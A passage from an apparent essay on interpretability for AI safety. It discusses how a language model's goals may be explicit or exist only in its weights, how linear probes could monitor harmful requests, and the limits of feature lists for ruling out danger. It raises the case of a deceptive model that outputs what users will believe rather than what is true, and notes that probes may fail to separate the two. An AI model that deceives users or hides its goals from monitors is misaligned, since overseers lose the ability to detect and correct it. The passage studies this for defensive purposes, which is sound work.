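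A language model could have a goal of this kind too. Suppose a model consistently recommends one company's products. It might have a feature for promoting the company, which later layers use whenever a user asks for advice. Or it might have separate features for questions about laptops, phones, headphones and so on, each with a small positive weight on the company's name. In the second case, a list of the model's features would contain only ordinary product categories, because the preference exists only in the weights.

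AlphaZero's search is another example. If it chose moves that lead to low values instead of high ones, the program would play to lose, using the same network to evaluate positions. The values are explicit, but the goal of winning lies in how the program uses them. Smith thinks this case is especially important because many arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that plan this way.

A defender of step 1 can answer that the most dangerous goals are more likely than simple habits to be explicit. The model with a separate weight for each product category would probably not recommend the company in a category it had never encountered. A model that pursued the same goal by different means in unfamiliar situations would benefit more from a state that represented the goal, since many later steps would use it. Claude plans rhymes in advance, which shows that language models can have such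 a state, at least for a short-term aim.

This is a good reason to look for explicit goals, but it doesn't guarantee that every dangerous goal is explicit. AlphaZero finds very different ways of winning in very different positions, even though its preference for winning is built into its procedure rather than represented explicitly. A large collection of inflexible habits can also do a lot of harm.

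### Finding one danger and ruling out all

Whether tacit goals matter depends on what we want from interpretability. A very incomplete list of features can be enough to find a dangerous representation. But to guarantee that a model has no dangerous goals, we need a complete list and a good reason to think that no goal exists only in the weights.

The results on harmful requests show why one method may not serve all these aims. A linear probe detected such requests almost perfectly, so a developer could use it today as a monitor that needs little computation. But the team could train it only because they knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. A search for unknown dangers would need a method that works without labels. The autoencoder does, but no single direction on its list detected harmful requests reliably. The probe also detects the user's intent rather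 than any goal the model may have.

The refusal direction is better evidence of something in the model itself, because erasing it changed how chat models behaved. By contrast, nobody has found a state that represents Leela's preference for safe moves.

Marks describes a further difficulty, which deception creates. A model that usually gives correct answers might have a mechanism that outputs what the model has computed to be true, or one that outputs what its user will believe is true. Both mechanisms give the same answer in most conversations, so it may be very hard to collect data that separates them, and a probe trained on labelled answers could detect either one. Marks thinks interpretability could be most valuable here, because researchers who understood the mechanisms might be able to tell them apart without such data.

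Marks's own example of working without such data, the professor-and-nurse experiment, turned out to be easier than he thought. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks still thinks the argument holds in principle but is now less confident that the method will work on harder cases.

Marks also doubts that interpretability has to be exhaustive to be useful. He thinks that if it is ever going to help, vague and approximate versions should help already. This is reasonable for finding problems and debugging models, but finding nothing alarming in an approximate list of features is only weak evidence that the network has no alarming features. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of relying on interpretability for safety.

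For a tacit goal, researchers would need to test the mechanism as well as the activations. With the model that favours one company, they could switch off small groups of weights and see which recommendations change. If one group affects every product category, the preference has a common cause that they could monitor or remove, even if no activation stands for it. If each category depends on a different group, they would have to find and remove the preference category by category, and they couldn't be sure they had thought of them all.
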